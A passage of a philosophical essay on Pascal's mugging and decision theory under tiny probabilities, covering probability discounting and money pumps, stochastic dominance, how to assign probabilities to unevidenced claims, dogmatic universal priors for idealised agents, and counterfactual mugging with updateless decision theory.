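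One can instead apply the cutoff to differences in probability. Kosonen describes a version of stochastic discounting that considers only gains and losses relative to the status quo, and it would ignore an increase of 10⁻¹⁶ in probability. But it must sometimes recommend an option with a lower chance of reaching some level of value and no higher chance of reaching any other. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* argues that any procedure for choosing which small chances to ignore either gives fanatical verdicts as bad as those of the orthodox theory or produces circular preferences.

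### Risks that add up

Someone who ignores each small risk can end up running a large one. Suppose a follower of Buffon can earn a penny by accepting a one-in-a-million chance of death. The risk is below the threshold, so this person ignores it and takes the penny. Accepting a million such offers would earn at most $10,000 and carry a 63 per cent chance of death.

Isaacs objected to Smith in 2016 that discounting goes wrong over a series of choices. Smith and Monton both reply that one should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The combined risk is then 63 per cent, which nobody may ignore. This is a sensible answer, and it is how Pascal would deal with a mugger who keeps coming back. But people must still work out which choices are similar and how many more to expect.

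The view is harder to apply when different people make the choices. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and a large number of defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough operators fire, at least one will almost certainly succeed. But if each operator ignores a tiny chance, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. The operators could instead consider whether they have a good chance as a group. But then an operator should fire if there are thousands of other systems and not if there are none, even though the other systems don't change this one's chance of stopping the asteroid.

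Ignoring small probabilities causes a similar problem when a risk is spread over many people. Suppose someone at a crowded celebration fires a gun into the air, and everybody enjoys the noise. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, so by the discounter's standard each is better off, but the bullet will probably hit somebody. A discounter who wants to condemn the shot has to say that it is worse overall although it is better for everyone, which violates ex ante Pareto. Bounded utility also conflicted with that principle, but the downside there was a slightly worse gamble for Alice. Here, insisting on the principle would permit serious injuries for the sake of a few seconds' fun.

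### Trading into a loss

Another of Kosonen's cases needs only two offers, and evaluating similar choices together doesn't help with it. The case is a problem for both tail discounting and stochastic discounting. The version below uses tail discounting with a threshold of 1 per cent and treats a dollar as a unit of utility.

A woman holds a ticket that has a 98 per cent chance of paying $1. In the remaining 2 per cent of cases, a fair coin decides whether she gains $1 or loses $1 million. Overall, she has a 99 per cent chance of gaining $1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million. The loss falls in the tail of outcomes that she ignores, so she values the ticket at $1, and would do so even if the loss were $1 billion.

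A dealer now offers to swap her ticket for an identical one that leaves her half a cent poorer in every case. If she declines, and the 2 per cent case comes up, the dealer will let her cancel the coin toss and receive nothing. She knows she would cancel, because by then the chance of losing $1 million would be one in two. So declining the swap gives her a 98 per cent chance of $1 and a 2 per cent chance of nothing. After cutting 1 per cent off each end, she values that at about 99 cents. The dealer's ticket is worth 99.5 cents to her, so she takes it.

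She has paid half a cent for a ticket that she already had. Whatever happens, she would have been half a cent richer if she had turned down both offers. She has also paid to give up a chance to get out of a coin toss for $1 million, which seems worse than losing the half-cent.

Decision theorists call this a money pump. It works because tail discounting violates independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. According to this axiom, if one gamble is better than another, it remains better when both are mixed with a third in the same proportion. The woman would rather have nothing than the coin toss, but she prefers the coin toss when each option is mixed with a 98 per cent chance of $1, because the mixing lowers the probability of the loss below her threshold.

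She could resolve at the start to keep her own ticket and refuse to cancel the toss. That would save the half-cent but commit her to an even chance of losing $1 million for the sake of a dollar. She could instead consider only the current offer and ignore what she will do later. That works here, but it loses money in a reversed series of offers that Kosonen describes. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) concludes that the independence problem undermines discounting, and adds that much of the argument applies to other theories that violate the independence axiom.

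Discounters can also lose money in a less alarming way. If a prize is good enough, they will pay a substantial sum to raise its probability from just below the threshold to just above it, however tiny the increase. It is strange for people who want to ignore small probabilities to care so much about a small change in one, but the payment does give them a slightly better chance of winning the prize.

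How much this should count against discounting depends on the alternative. A fanatic who foresees switching from Blue Plus to Green also chooses something certain to turn out worse than another available option. But the fanatic's case needs a lottery with infinitely many possible prizes, which one can hope nobody will ever offer, while the discounter's needs only three outcomes and a dealer.

### Chances that never come up

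So far the threshold has rested on the intuition that some chances are too small to bother with. The long-run argument for expected utility may justify it better. Over many independent gambles, the average result will very probably be close to the expected one, so maximising expected utility will very probably be the best policy. But this holds only if there are enough gambles for the rare wins to occur.

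*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* builds a threshold on this point. Someone offers to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, and the chance that the offer is genuine is 10⁻²¹. A person who accepted one such deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion of them. The chance that not one would pay off is 0.999999999998. The post therefore proposes to ignore a probability if

(number of such deals in a lifetime) × probability < 1.

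Kosonen makes a related point about Satan's repeated coin flips for humanity. If people ought to follow whichever policy is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best, they ought to refuse Satan, even though accepting has higher expected utility. The long-run argument therefore can't show that people should always maximise expected utility.

The proposal works badly as a threshold for ordinary risks. Most people will never be in a crash in which a seat belt saves their life, so the expected number of such crashes is below one, and the post concedes that under its rule they should not wear one. A comment describes an "Inverse Lottery" in which 10,000 people take tickets. One of them, chosen at random, has to pay $20,000, and the others receive $1 each. Each player ignores the 1-in-10,000 chance of having to pay and expects to win the dollar, and the organiser makes $10,001.

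Lowering the cut-off from one expected occurrence per lifetime to a thousandth would again justify wearing a seat belt. But an event with a 1 per cent chance of happening in a lifetime does not recur often enough to average out, so the proposal's original long-run justification does not support the lower cut-off. Any cut-off also creates an abrupt change. With a cut-off of one, someone who lives 80 years would ignore a disaster that strikes every 80.01 years on average, while one that strikes every 79.99 years could dominate every decision.

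A better response is to pool the risks. A person will probably suffer some crash, fire or illness at some point, so a policy of taking precautions is likely to help them, while a policy of paying muggers almost certainly never will. This seems to describe correctly why people wear seat belts and refuse to pay the mugger. It also handles another comment's example, in which an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases.

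The answer still depends on whose gambles are counted together, and the post leaves open whether to count those of one person's life or those of the whole species. If each of 8 billion people could accept 1.9 billion deals with muggers, about 1,500 of those deals would be expected to pay off at Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶. The chance of a payoff would then no longer be too small to come up, assuming the muggers are independent of one another. But if nobody has magical powers, all the deals fail together, just as all donations to positronium research fail if the universe has the wrong structure.

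Even if the long-run argument for expected utility theory fails at small probabilities, it doesn't follow that one may ignore them. The theory can also be defended with axioms, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which are supposed to hold for a single choice as much as for a billion. Independence is one of those axioms, and the woman with the ticket is an example of what can happen to someone who violates it.

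### Dominance without a threshold

In *Exceeding Expectations*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney tries to get much of what discounters want without a probability threshold. His theory rules out an option only if another stochastically dominates it, which means the other option gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Anyone who picks the dominated option gives up some chance of a good result and gets nothing in return.

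This test is too permissive to help Pascal much when he applies it to one choice in isolation, but it becomes much stricter once he accounts for his uncertainty about the rest of the world.

Suppose a donor cares about the total number of good lives. Before the donation, the most likely total is a million, and the probability falls by 0.1 per cent with each life above or below that. The donor can save one life for certain, or take a chance p of saving V lives. The gamble's outcome is independent of what happens in the rest of the world.

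Consider any level below a million. Saving one life shifts every possible total up by one, which reduces the chance of falling short of that level by 0.1 per cent. The gamble reduces it by

p × (1 − 0.999ⱽ).

The gamble dominates if this is at least 0.1 per cent, because at higher levels it compares even better.

| Option | Expected lives saved | Reduction in the chance of falling short |
|---|---|---|
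| One life for certain | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 chance of saving 20 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000 | 10 | 0.6% |
| 1 in a million chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁹⁴ | 0.0001% |

The second and third options dominate the sure life, so the donor has to prefer them. Without the uncertainty about everyone else, neither would dominate it, because the sure option would give a better chance of saving at least one person. The last option doesn't dominate the sure life, however many lives are at stake, because the expression in brackets can't exceed 1. But it isn't dominated either, because it gives a far better chance of an enormous total, so the donor may choose it but doesn't have to.

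This produces something like a threshold of one in 1,000, which follows from the donor's uncertainty and the size of the sure gain, so nobody has to choose it. If each further life made a total only 0.0001 per cent less likely, the threshold would be one in a million. There is no partition problem, because dividing an outcome into smaller ones doesn't change the chance of reaching any level.

The shape of the uncertainty matters as much as its size. With a bell curve, the probabilities fall faster and faster away from the middle. For a low enough level of value, one extra life for certain removes almost all the chance of falling short of that level, whereas a gamble that fails with probability 1 − p leaves at least 1 − p of that chance. No gamble then dominates the sure life, and the theory is as permissive as it was when the choice was considered in isolation. The theory's advice therefore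 depends on how people should spread their beliefs over very good and very bad worlds, which is hardly easier to settle than where to put a threshold.

In the original theory, dominance was the only test. Tarsney now holds the permissive view described earlier, which also requires people to be consistent over a series of choices. It allows people to maximise a bounded utility function, for example. He thinks uncertainty about the rest of the world will often, though not always, lead such people to the same choices as maximising expected value would.

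Stochastic dominance may favour paying Bostrom's mugger. If Pascal cares about everyone's happy days, the sure gain from refusing is one day, and the probability that the mugger delivers is 10⁻¹⁶. As in the donor example, paying dominates if Pascal's uncertainty about the total extends over more than about 10¹⁶ days, with tails that thin out no faster than the donor's. That is roughly 400 billion lifetimes of 70 years, and anyone who wonders whether there are other civilisations could easily be that unsure. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the uncertainty would have to extend over 10¹⁰⁰ days, so Pascal could probably refuse.

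## What probability to give an agent for whom there is no evidence

Under Tarsney's theory, what Pascal should do depends on the probability he gives the mugger. Pascal more or less made up his 10⁻¹⁶, and he didn't have to answer with a small fraction. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, consider whether the probability of the God of the wager might be zero, infinitesimal, very low, imprecise or undefined. Pascal could give any of these answers for the mugger too.

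### Zero

A strict atheist, who gives God's existence a probability of zero, can ignore the wager, because zero times infinity is usually taken to be zero. Wagering for God is then worth f₁ and wagering against is worth f₃, the payoffs if God does not exist, and Pascal's argument does not imply that f₁ is larger. Someone who gives the mugger's promise a probability of zero can ignore it too, since zero times any number of happy days is zero.

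The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one reason for this answer, that the idea of an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being may be contradictory. Pascal can't make this objection to the mugger, whose story is outlandish but seems coherent.

Many philosophers accept a principle called regularity, which allows a probability of zero only for impossibilities. One argument for it is that people's evidence is rarely good enough for certainty. Another is that someone who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero should be willing to accept a bet in which they lose everything if it is true and gain nothing if it is false, which seems foolish if the hypothesis could be true at all.

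The best argument is that a person who starts at zero can never learn otherwise. Suppose the sky tears open, and this is a trillion times more probable if the mugger is honest than if not. Then

odds after the evidence = 0 × 10¹² = 0.

If Pascal gave the mugger's claim a probability of zero, he would have to keep finding other explanations even if the mugger delivered the happy days one after another. If he saw something that had a probability of zero under every other explanation, Bayes' rule would give no answer.

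The case against regularity comes from situations with too many possibilities for each to get a positive probability. A radium atom might decay at exactly noon, but Hájek and Jackson point out that the probability of this is zero, as it is for every other exact instant, so an event with probability zero can still be possible. *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) proves that if the range of possibilities is large enough, no assignment of probabilities can be regular, even one that uses infinitesimals. If probabilities are ordinary numbers, most of Cargile's gods, one for each real number, must have probability zero.

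The atom example does little to justify giving the mugger a probability of zero. Instants get zero in that example because a total probability of 1 has to cover a continuum of them. The stories a mugger could tell in a finite number of words can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a total of 1 is enough to give every story a probability above zero.

### Infinitesimal

Pascal seems to have considered and excluded infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but below every ordinary positive fraction, since he specified "a finite number of chances of loss" for each chance of gain. If he had allowed them, the outcome of the wager would depend on how the infinitesimal probability compared with the infinite prize, as in Hájek's example of a sceptic who multiplies a prize of ω by a probability of 1/ω. Hájek and Jackson report that the philosopher Sylvia Wenmackers has asked whether the infinite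 range of possible gods could justify assigning an infinitesimal probability to Pascal's God, and whether people are capable of holding such a probability.

If Pascal assigns the mugger's claim an infinitesimal probability, even 3↑↑↑↑3 happy days are worth less than his wallet, because an infinitesimal times any finite number is still infinitesimal. But in practice he would be as closed-minded as if he had assigned a probability of zero, since multiplying infinitesimal odds by any finite likelihood ratio leaves them infinitesimal. His odds would remain negligible after he saw a torn sky with a likelihood ratio of a billion, or even after he received a googol bits of evidence, which would be enough to persuade Pascal's Muggle.

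Philosophers also disagree about whether infinitesimals rescue regularity. Timothy Williamson considers a fair coin tossed forever. Let x be the probability that it always lands heads. For that to happen, the first toss must land heads and so must all the later ones. The later tosses are also an endless series, so if the probability that they all land heads is also x, then x = ½x. Only zero satisfies this, although the coin could land heads every time. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, replies that we should keep regularity and give up the assumption that dropping the first toss leaves the probability unchanged. Easwaran, in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, argues that the wish to save regularity with a richer set of numbers rests on mistakes. Either way, Pascal wants a probability that lets him resist a promise but still responds to evidence, and an infinitesimal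 does not respond to evidence.

### Very low

Evidence can raise an ordinary small probability. About 53 bits of evidence would bring a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to even odds. But however small the probability we assign, the mugger can offset it by promising a large enough payoff.

Hájek and Jackson point out that the problem doesn't require a mugger. There is some chance that a random person in a stadium, who has never spoken to you, would repay the gift of your wallet with a vast number of happy days, so by the same arithmetic you should give it to them. There is also some chance that they would repay it with misery, and Hájek and Jackson find it hard to see what the sum would be.

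### Ranges and gaps

Perhaps Pascal shouldn't have given a single probability. Hájek and Jackson ask how likely it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Few people would answer 0.6432, and many couldn't say whether the chance is above one half. Our evidence about visitors from the Seventh Dimension is surely worse than our evidence about the pantry. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal at one point offers a range, from infinitesimally above zero to one in 10 quadrillion.

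The dispute over the wager is about whether the range of probabilities may include zero. An infinitesimal lower end would satisfy regularity, but the wager would then depend again on how infinitesimals combine with infinite prizes. In the mugging, Pascal's range makes the promise of 10¹⁸ days worth anything from practically nothing to 100 days. The wallet's value of one day falls between these, so he again needs a rule for choosing with ranges.

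Under a cautious rule that compares the worst cases, he should keep the wallet. But the rule protects him only against promises, and Yudkowsky's mugger already makes threats. Suppose the mugger threatens to take 10¹⁸ happy days from him if he refuses. At the top of the range, he loses 100 days in expectation by refusing and one by paying, so under the same rule he should pay.

The remaining answer is that there is no probability to give. Pascal wrote that "reason can decide nothing here" about God's existence, which Hájek and Jackson compare to the toss of a coin about which we know nothing. If the probability is undefined, so is the expected utility of wagering, and the argument can't be made. But the calculation doesn't favour keeping the wallet either. If Pascal also refuses to give a probability to any other hidden being who might respond to something he does, all his acts have undefined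 expected utility, much like a dinner that might end in the Pasadena game.

Some choices don't require probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a magician's coin that could have any bias. A bet on heads pays two dollars if the coin lands heads and one if it lands tails, while a bet on tails pays nothing or one dollar. Heads is the better bet whatever the coin's bias. Pascal offered an argument of this kind for God, assuming that the wagerer loses nothing if God doesn't exist. The mugger has no such argument, because Pascal loses his wallet if the mugger is lying.

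### Whether a complexity prior supplies the number

The probability that a complexity prior gives the mugger's story depends on the programming language, because the length of the shortest program for the story does. As noted earlier, a change of language shifts every prior by at most a fixed factor. That may be reassuring for ordinary purposes, but not for the mugging, because the factor can be huge. If the interpreter needed to run one language in the other takes 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, the factor can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰. A story with probability 10⁻¹⁶ in one language might then have probability 10⁻⁴⁶ in the other. If we are free to choose any universal machine (the idealised computer that fixes the language), the factor has no limit. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that the ratio between the probabilities that two such machines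 give to the same sequence of data "can be literally anything".

The choice of language can reverse a prediction. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the example of someone who has seen ten zeros in a row. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, so a person who measures simplicity in Python would expect another zero. But one could design a language in which the second program is shorter, and a person who used that language would expect a one. Without a reason to call Python the more natural language, the prior gives no basis for choosing between the two predictions.

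Defenders answer that enough data removes the disagreement. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* argues that the language matters only for short sequences, and that one can make any sequence long by putting existing scientific knowledge at the front. Neth accepts that the ideal priors converge with more data, but nobody can compute them, and the approximations that a person or machine could use don't always converge.

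I doubt that convergence would help Pascal much. Predictions can be close without agreeing to the 16 decimal places that the mugger's offer requires. And someone who never gives away a wallet collects no data about what happens after giving one away.

Even with a fixed language, the complexity prior may not give a single probability. Some programs fit everything so far and then stop without predicting anything further. Suppose that 50 per cent of the weight is on programs that predict one outcome, 30 per cent on programs that predict another, and 20 per cent on programs that have stopped. The probabilities of the two outcomes add up to only 0.8. Some writers treat the missing 0.2 as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat it as total ignorance, in which case the prior gives the first outcome a range of probabilities, from 0.5 to 0.7.

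### A belief that never gets tested

The choice of language can do more damage when an agent has to act. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) considers AIXI, the idealised agent described earlier, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The paper takes any computable policy, however foolish, and adds a hypothesis under which the world looks normal as long as the agent follows that policy, but the reward is 0 forever if the agent ever departs from it.

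They show that some universal machine gives this hypothesis a weight of ½, and gives an ordinary complexity prior a weight of ε/2, where ε can be as small as one likes. Take ε = 0.01. Among these two, the punishing hypothesis has a probability of

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.005) = 0.99.

While the agent obeys, both hypotheses predict the same observations. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so the agent's belief in the punishing hypothesis stays at 99 per cent however long it obeys. Suppose obeying brings an average reward of 0.1. Disobeying could bring the maximum reward of 1, but only if the punishing hypothesis is false, so its expected reward is at most about 0.01. The agent therefore keeps obeying and never finds out whether the punishment is real.

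Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent predicts binary digits and sticks to a policy that gets a third of them right, although guessing at random would get half. The agent would abandon the policy only if it expected a reward of less than ε from following it, because it would then have little to lose.

The language behind such a prior is contrived, but it is hard to exclude. With ε = 0.01, running the ordinary language inside the dogmatic one takes only seven extra bits. Running the dogmatic language inside the ordinary one takes more, since the program has to spell out the policy. One could require short translations in both directions, but Leike and Hutter observe that this only moves the problem to the choice of starting language. They also describe Markus Müller's attempt to identify natural machines by the length of the programs they need to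 simulate one another, which failed because the procedure has no stable result.

Another remedy is to make the agent experiment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. The dogmatic agent would then sometimes disobey and learn from the result. But some punishments are real. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites a result that any agent certain to learn the best policy in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. The paper prefers to leave experiments to trusted mentors, and deliberately makes its agent fear a huge loss if it does something unprecedented. Such a fear can be useful even if nobody has tested it, provided that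 someone competent chose what the agent should fear.

No one has made that choice for a predictor that nobody has met. A belief that it punishes disobedience may last forever, but only because people who obey never test it, so the belief's survival is no evidence that it is true. One can also invent such a predictor to enforce any policy, including the opposite one. Leike and Hutter's agent had to be 99 per cent sure of the punishment, because its rewards were bounded. If penalties are unbounded, a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is enough to rule out an experiment worth one happy day, provided that the punishment exceeds 10¹⁶ days. Someone who took seriously every such punishment for trying something new, but none for failing to try it, could never try anything new.

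### Whether the mugger's words are evidence

Unlike the unmet predictor, the mugger has at least said something. Whether that should raise Pascal's probability depends on its likelihood ratio.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both treat the mugger's promise as some evidence that it is true, or at least not as evidence against it, but Hiller and Hasan think it is evidence against. A being who could give out quadrillions of happy days would have little need for Pascal's wallet, whereas people without such powers often want wallets. A request for the wallet is therefore much more probable from an ordinary thief, so the likelihood ratio for the mugger having such powers is below 1. The stranger in their paper applies the same argument to the reader, who would be unlikely to learn of a real offer of bliss from an imaginary mugger in a philosophy journal.

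Suppose that before the mugger spoke, Pascal gave 10⁻¹⁶ to the hypothesis that this person has the powers and would keep such a promise. At probabilities this small, the odds are practically the same number, so

odds after the offer = 10⁻¹⁶ × likelihood ratio.

The mugger offers 10¹⁸ days, and the wallet is worth one.

| Likelihood ratio of the offer | Odds after the offer | Expected happy days | Promise needed to break even |
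|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ days |
| 1 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 100 | 10¹⁶ days |
| 1/1,000 | 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.1 | 10¹⁹ days |

If Hiller and Hasan are right, and the ratio is something like 1/1,000, Pascal should refuse. This improves on the original story and doesn't require him to ignore anything. But the mugger can respond by promising more. To refuse 3↑↑↑↑3 days on these grounds, Pascal would have to be almost unimaginably sure that no being with such powers would ever ask for a wallet. Such a being might be conducting a test or have its own reasons for wanting the wallet, and nobody knows enough about such beings to rule that out with the required confidence.

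Yudkowsky's objection to cancellation applies here too, because the offer can lower two opposite probabilities by different amounts. It can therefore be evidence against the mugger and still give Pascal a reason to pay. Suppose Pascal began with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ for a being who rewards people for paying and the same for one who rewards them for refusing. The offer makes the first being 1,000 times less likely and the second, which has less reason to make the offer, 10,000 times less likely. The probabilities are now 10⁻¹⁹ and 10⁻²⁰, a difference of 9 × 10⁻²⁰. If the mugger promises 10²⁰ days, paying is worth nine days more than refusing, before subtracting the value of the wallet.

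### What each view needs the answer to be

Fanatics need the agent to have a positive real probability. If the probability were zero, Pascal would not have to accept any offer, and if it were infinitesimal, he would not have to accept any finite offer. If no probability were assigned, the fanatic could not compare accepting with refusing. Any likelihood ratio in the table would do, since it changes only how large the promised payoff must be.

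People who accept a limit on utility need a probability that is low enough, but it usually doesn't have to be accurate. With the limit of 10¹² days used earlier, Pascal can refuse as long as the probability is below 10⁻¹². Even after a likelihood ratio of 10 in the mugger's favour, the probability is a thousand times too small for him to accept. He can also use a range of probabilities, if its upper end is below 10⁻¹².

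Those who ignore small probabilities have less room for error. Monton's threshold lies between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, so Pascal can refuse if the offer has a likelihood ratio of 1 or less, but not if the ratio is 10 and the promise is large enough. His whole decision can therefore depend on whether a thief's word counts slightly for or slightly against the thief, which is a lot to rest on a judgement nobody can make precisely.

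If probability must fall as the payoff grows, neither a single number nor a complexity prior in any language will work. Pascal needs a rule that sets a probability for each payoff, such as one that gives every promise an expected value of a thousandth of a day. Evidence with a fixed likelihood ratio of 10 then does little harm, because it raises the expected value only to a hundredth of a day, whatever the mugger promises. The rule fails only if larger promises are also better evidence, and it is hard to see why they would be.

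The argument that the vast payoffs cancel out doesn't depend on any particular probability. It does require that paying the mugger be exactly as likely to bring a vast payoff as refusing, even after taking into account what the mugger says.

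## Choosing a policy towards predictors one has not met

A mugger has to appear and make a demand, but a predictor that nobody has met might already be rewarding or punishing people for what they would do. By the time it appeared, it might be too late to change its decision. This gives a person some reason to choose a policy now, before there is any evidence about which predictors exist.

### Counterfactual mugging

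Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes a predictor of this kind. Omega appears and explains that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega is asking for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have handed over $10,000, but only to someone who it predicted would pay on tails. Omega is completely honest and will never come back. Paying now seems to achieve nothing, because the coin has already landed. But before the toss, the two policies were worth

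paying: (½ × $10,000) − (½ × $100) = $4,950,

refusing: $0.

According to LessWrong, the forum where Nesov posted the problem, people generally agree that anyone who can commit in advance to paying should do so. They disagree about someone who didn't commit, and Nesov's victim had no chance to, since nobody mentioned the game until after the toss. Causal decision theory judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory judges it by what one should expect on learning that one has done it. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of either theory would agree to pay if asked beforehand but refuse when Omega asks after the toss.

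A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* gives an example that makes paying Omega seem less strange. Two $100 lottery tickets are left, and one wins $10,000. You are away, so a neighbour buys one on your behalf, and it loses. Many people would feel that they owed the neighbour $100. But some of that feeling comes from the friendship and from wanting the neighbour to do the same again, and neither reason applies to Omega.

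The same reasoning can matter when nobody offers a prize. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability that the card is high. Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he will know that any hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar half the time. If she never shows her card, she loses only 25 cents each time. So she does better on average with a policy that costs her 25 cents whenever her card is low.

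Updateless choice generalizes this into a rule: act on the policy that would have looked best before any observation was made. Wei Dai gave the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). An agent considers every program that might describe the world and how each would run under each possible response to its present observations. It then picks the response with the highest expected utility over all these programs. The agent keeps even the worlds that its observations rule out, and ignores a world only if its response makes no difference there. Its response to tails does make a difference in the world where the coin landed heads, because Omega predicts that response.

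The agent can still respond to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an urn starts with five red balls and five white ones, and the agent has to state the probability that the next ball drawn is red. The best policy is to say 1/2 at first and 4/9 after a red ball is drawn, which matches Bayes' rule.

With Omega, however, the person who pays gains nothing. *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that the $10,000 goes to another possible self, whom the payer no longer believes in. Whether this is a good exchange depends entirely on the probabilities the agent started with.

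### Omega against Nomega

Another comment under Nesov's post introduced a rival predictor, Nomega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. It does this without making an offer or asking any questions. Suppose exactly one of the two exists and, before any observation, they are equally likely.

| | Probability | Policy of paying Omega | Policy of refusing |
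|---|---|---|---|
| Omega exists, heads | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega exists, tails | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega exists | 0.5 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Expected value | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

Refusing is worth about twice as much. More generally, let o be the prior probability of Omega and n that of Nomega. Paying is worth 4,950 × o and refusing is worth 10,000 × n, so paying is the better policy only if

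n/o < 0.495.

In other words, Nomega has to be less than about half as likely as Omega. Only the ratio matters, so the result would be the same if both priors were around one in a trillion. In Bostrom's mugging, Pascal gives up his wallet whether or not the mugger has any powers, but here an agent loses $100 only if Omega is real. A low prior for Omega therefore reduces the expected cost and the expected benefit by the same factor.

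An agent that updates on its observations can ignore Nomega once it has met Omega. But by the same reasoning, it should ignore the possibility that the coin landed heads, since it can see tails, and then it has no reason to pay. An updateless agent still considers both possibilities, so the reasoning it uses to justify paying Omega also requires it to consider a predictor it will never meet.

### Reasons to favour Omega

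One reply is that the problem's terms exclude Nomega. Nesov described a world with Omega and a coin, and if we may add other predictors, we can get any answer to any puzzle. For example, adding a being that pays $2 million to people who would take both boxes would reverse the case for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. The reply is fair if the question is what a theory recommends in Nesov's story, but it doesn't help someone choosing a policy in real life, who hasn't been told which predictors exist. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out more generally that applying updateless choice to a single problem assumes that nothing else in the agent's prior would change the answer, which is a large assumption when the prior is as broad as Solomonoff's.

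Another reply is that every predictor has a dual, which rewards exactly what the first one punishes. A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* proposes Metanomega, which pays people who would have paid Omega. If Metanomega is as likely as Nomega and pays as much, the sums become

paying: (4,950 × o) + (10,000 × n),

refusing: 10,000 × n,

and paying wins again, whatever n is. Omega itself has a dual too, a being that says what Omega says but rewards people who refuse. It would be lying, however, and the problem stipulates that the predictor is honest.

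This argument also relies on cancellation, and it needs the same exact balance. If Nomega and Metanomega pay a trillion dollars and are each about as likely as Omega, a difference of one part in 100 million between their probabilities outweighs Omega's offer. Equal ignorance may justify an exact balance while no predictor has appeared. But at that stage Omega is also just a being someone has described, so the same balance applies to it, and there is no reason to commit to paying it or to refusing it.

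Someone who uses a complexity prior can argue that Nomega must be less likely than Omega. Nomega rewards people for refusing Omega's offer, so a program for Nomega has to include a description of that offer, which makes it longer than a program for Omega. One extra bit would make Nomega half as likely as Omega, but the ratio has to be below 0.495. Two extra bits would be enough, and the real difference could easily be a hundred.

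Under a complexity prior, a hundred extra bits of program length divide the probability by about 10³⁰, so a Nomega that offers 10³⁰ times as much has the same effect as before. The original mugging defeats a complexity prior in this way. The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. And a predictor can reward refusal without any reference to Omega. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward anyone who makes decisions by updating on the evidence. An agent that begins with a 50 per cent chance of ending up there will refuse Omega on Earth if the lizards' reward is large enough. It isn't obvious that a program for such lizards would be longer than one for Omega, its coin and its conditional promise.

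The most natural reply is that Omega has at least appeared. This reply requires the agent to take account of Omega's arrival but ignore how the coin landed. That gives the answer most people expect from the puzzle, but updateless choice doesn't explain why the agent should choose from exactly that state of knowledge. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the same problem with an urn. Omega collects if the marble inside is blue and pays out if it is red. A person has spent years gathering evidence about the colour, and their estimate has risen and fallen over that time. The calculation could use any of these estimates, and they can give different answers.

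An agent that chooses its policy from too early a state of ignorance can lose money. In the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Omega asks for money because of what it would have paid if the second prime number had been 4. Few people would pay for the sake of that world, even if they could imagine being ignorant enough to think it possible. One participant calls an Omega that picks such conditions a cheapskate not worth dealing with.

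### Waiting for evidence

An agent that updates doesn't need a view on all possible predictors in advance. Suppose it starts with Omega and Nomega equally likely, and Omega arrives before tossing the coin, with good evidence of its identity. The agent can then rule out Nomega and bind itself to pay, for instance by signing a contract to lose $1,000 if it doesn't, as Nesov suggests. It then expects to gain $4,950. An updateless agent with the same prior refuses, even though it knows that Omega is real and that the coin has not been tossed, because it still gives weight to the world in which Nomega pays.

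If Omega arrives after tossing tails, the updating agent keeps its $100, but such an agent gets nothing when the coin lands heads. Updating therefore loses money when a predictor gives no warning. An agent that refuses to update can instead lose money because of predictors that don't exist. For someone who has never met a predictor, the risk from refusing to update seems worse, because any imaginary predictor can create it, while updating loses money only if the predictor is real.

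*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case that makes strict updateless choice look worse. Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If paying was the right policy the first time, it is right every time, so the agent pays forever. The post considers a compromise in which an agent may act updatelessly for a while but must eventually take every fact into account. Such an agent would eventually stop paying Omega and obeying the lizards.

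The usual objection to a compromise is that an agent expecting to update later has a reason to rewrite itself now to prevent the update. The post replies that this objection assumes the agent trusts its prior. Someone who suspects that their prior includes a lot of nonsense has a good reason to let later evidence overrule it, and anyone who has thought seriously about Lizard World probably has that suspicion.

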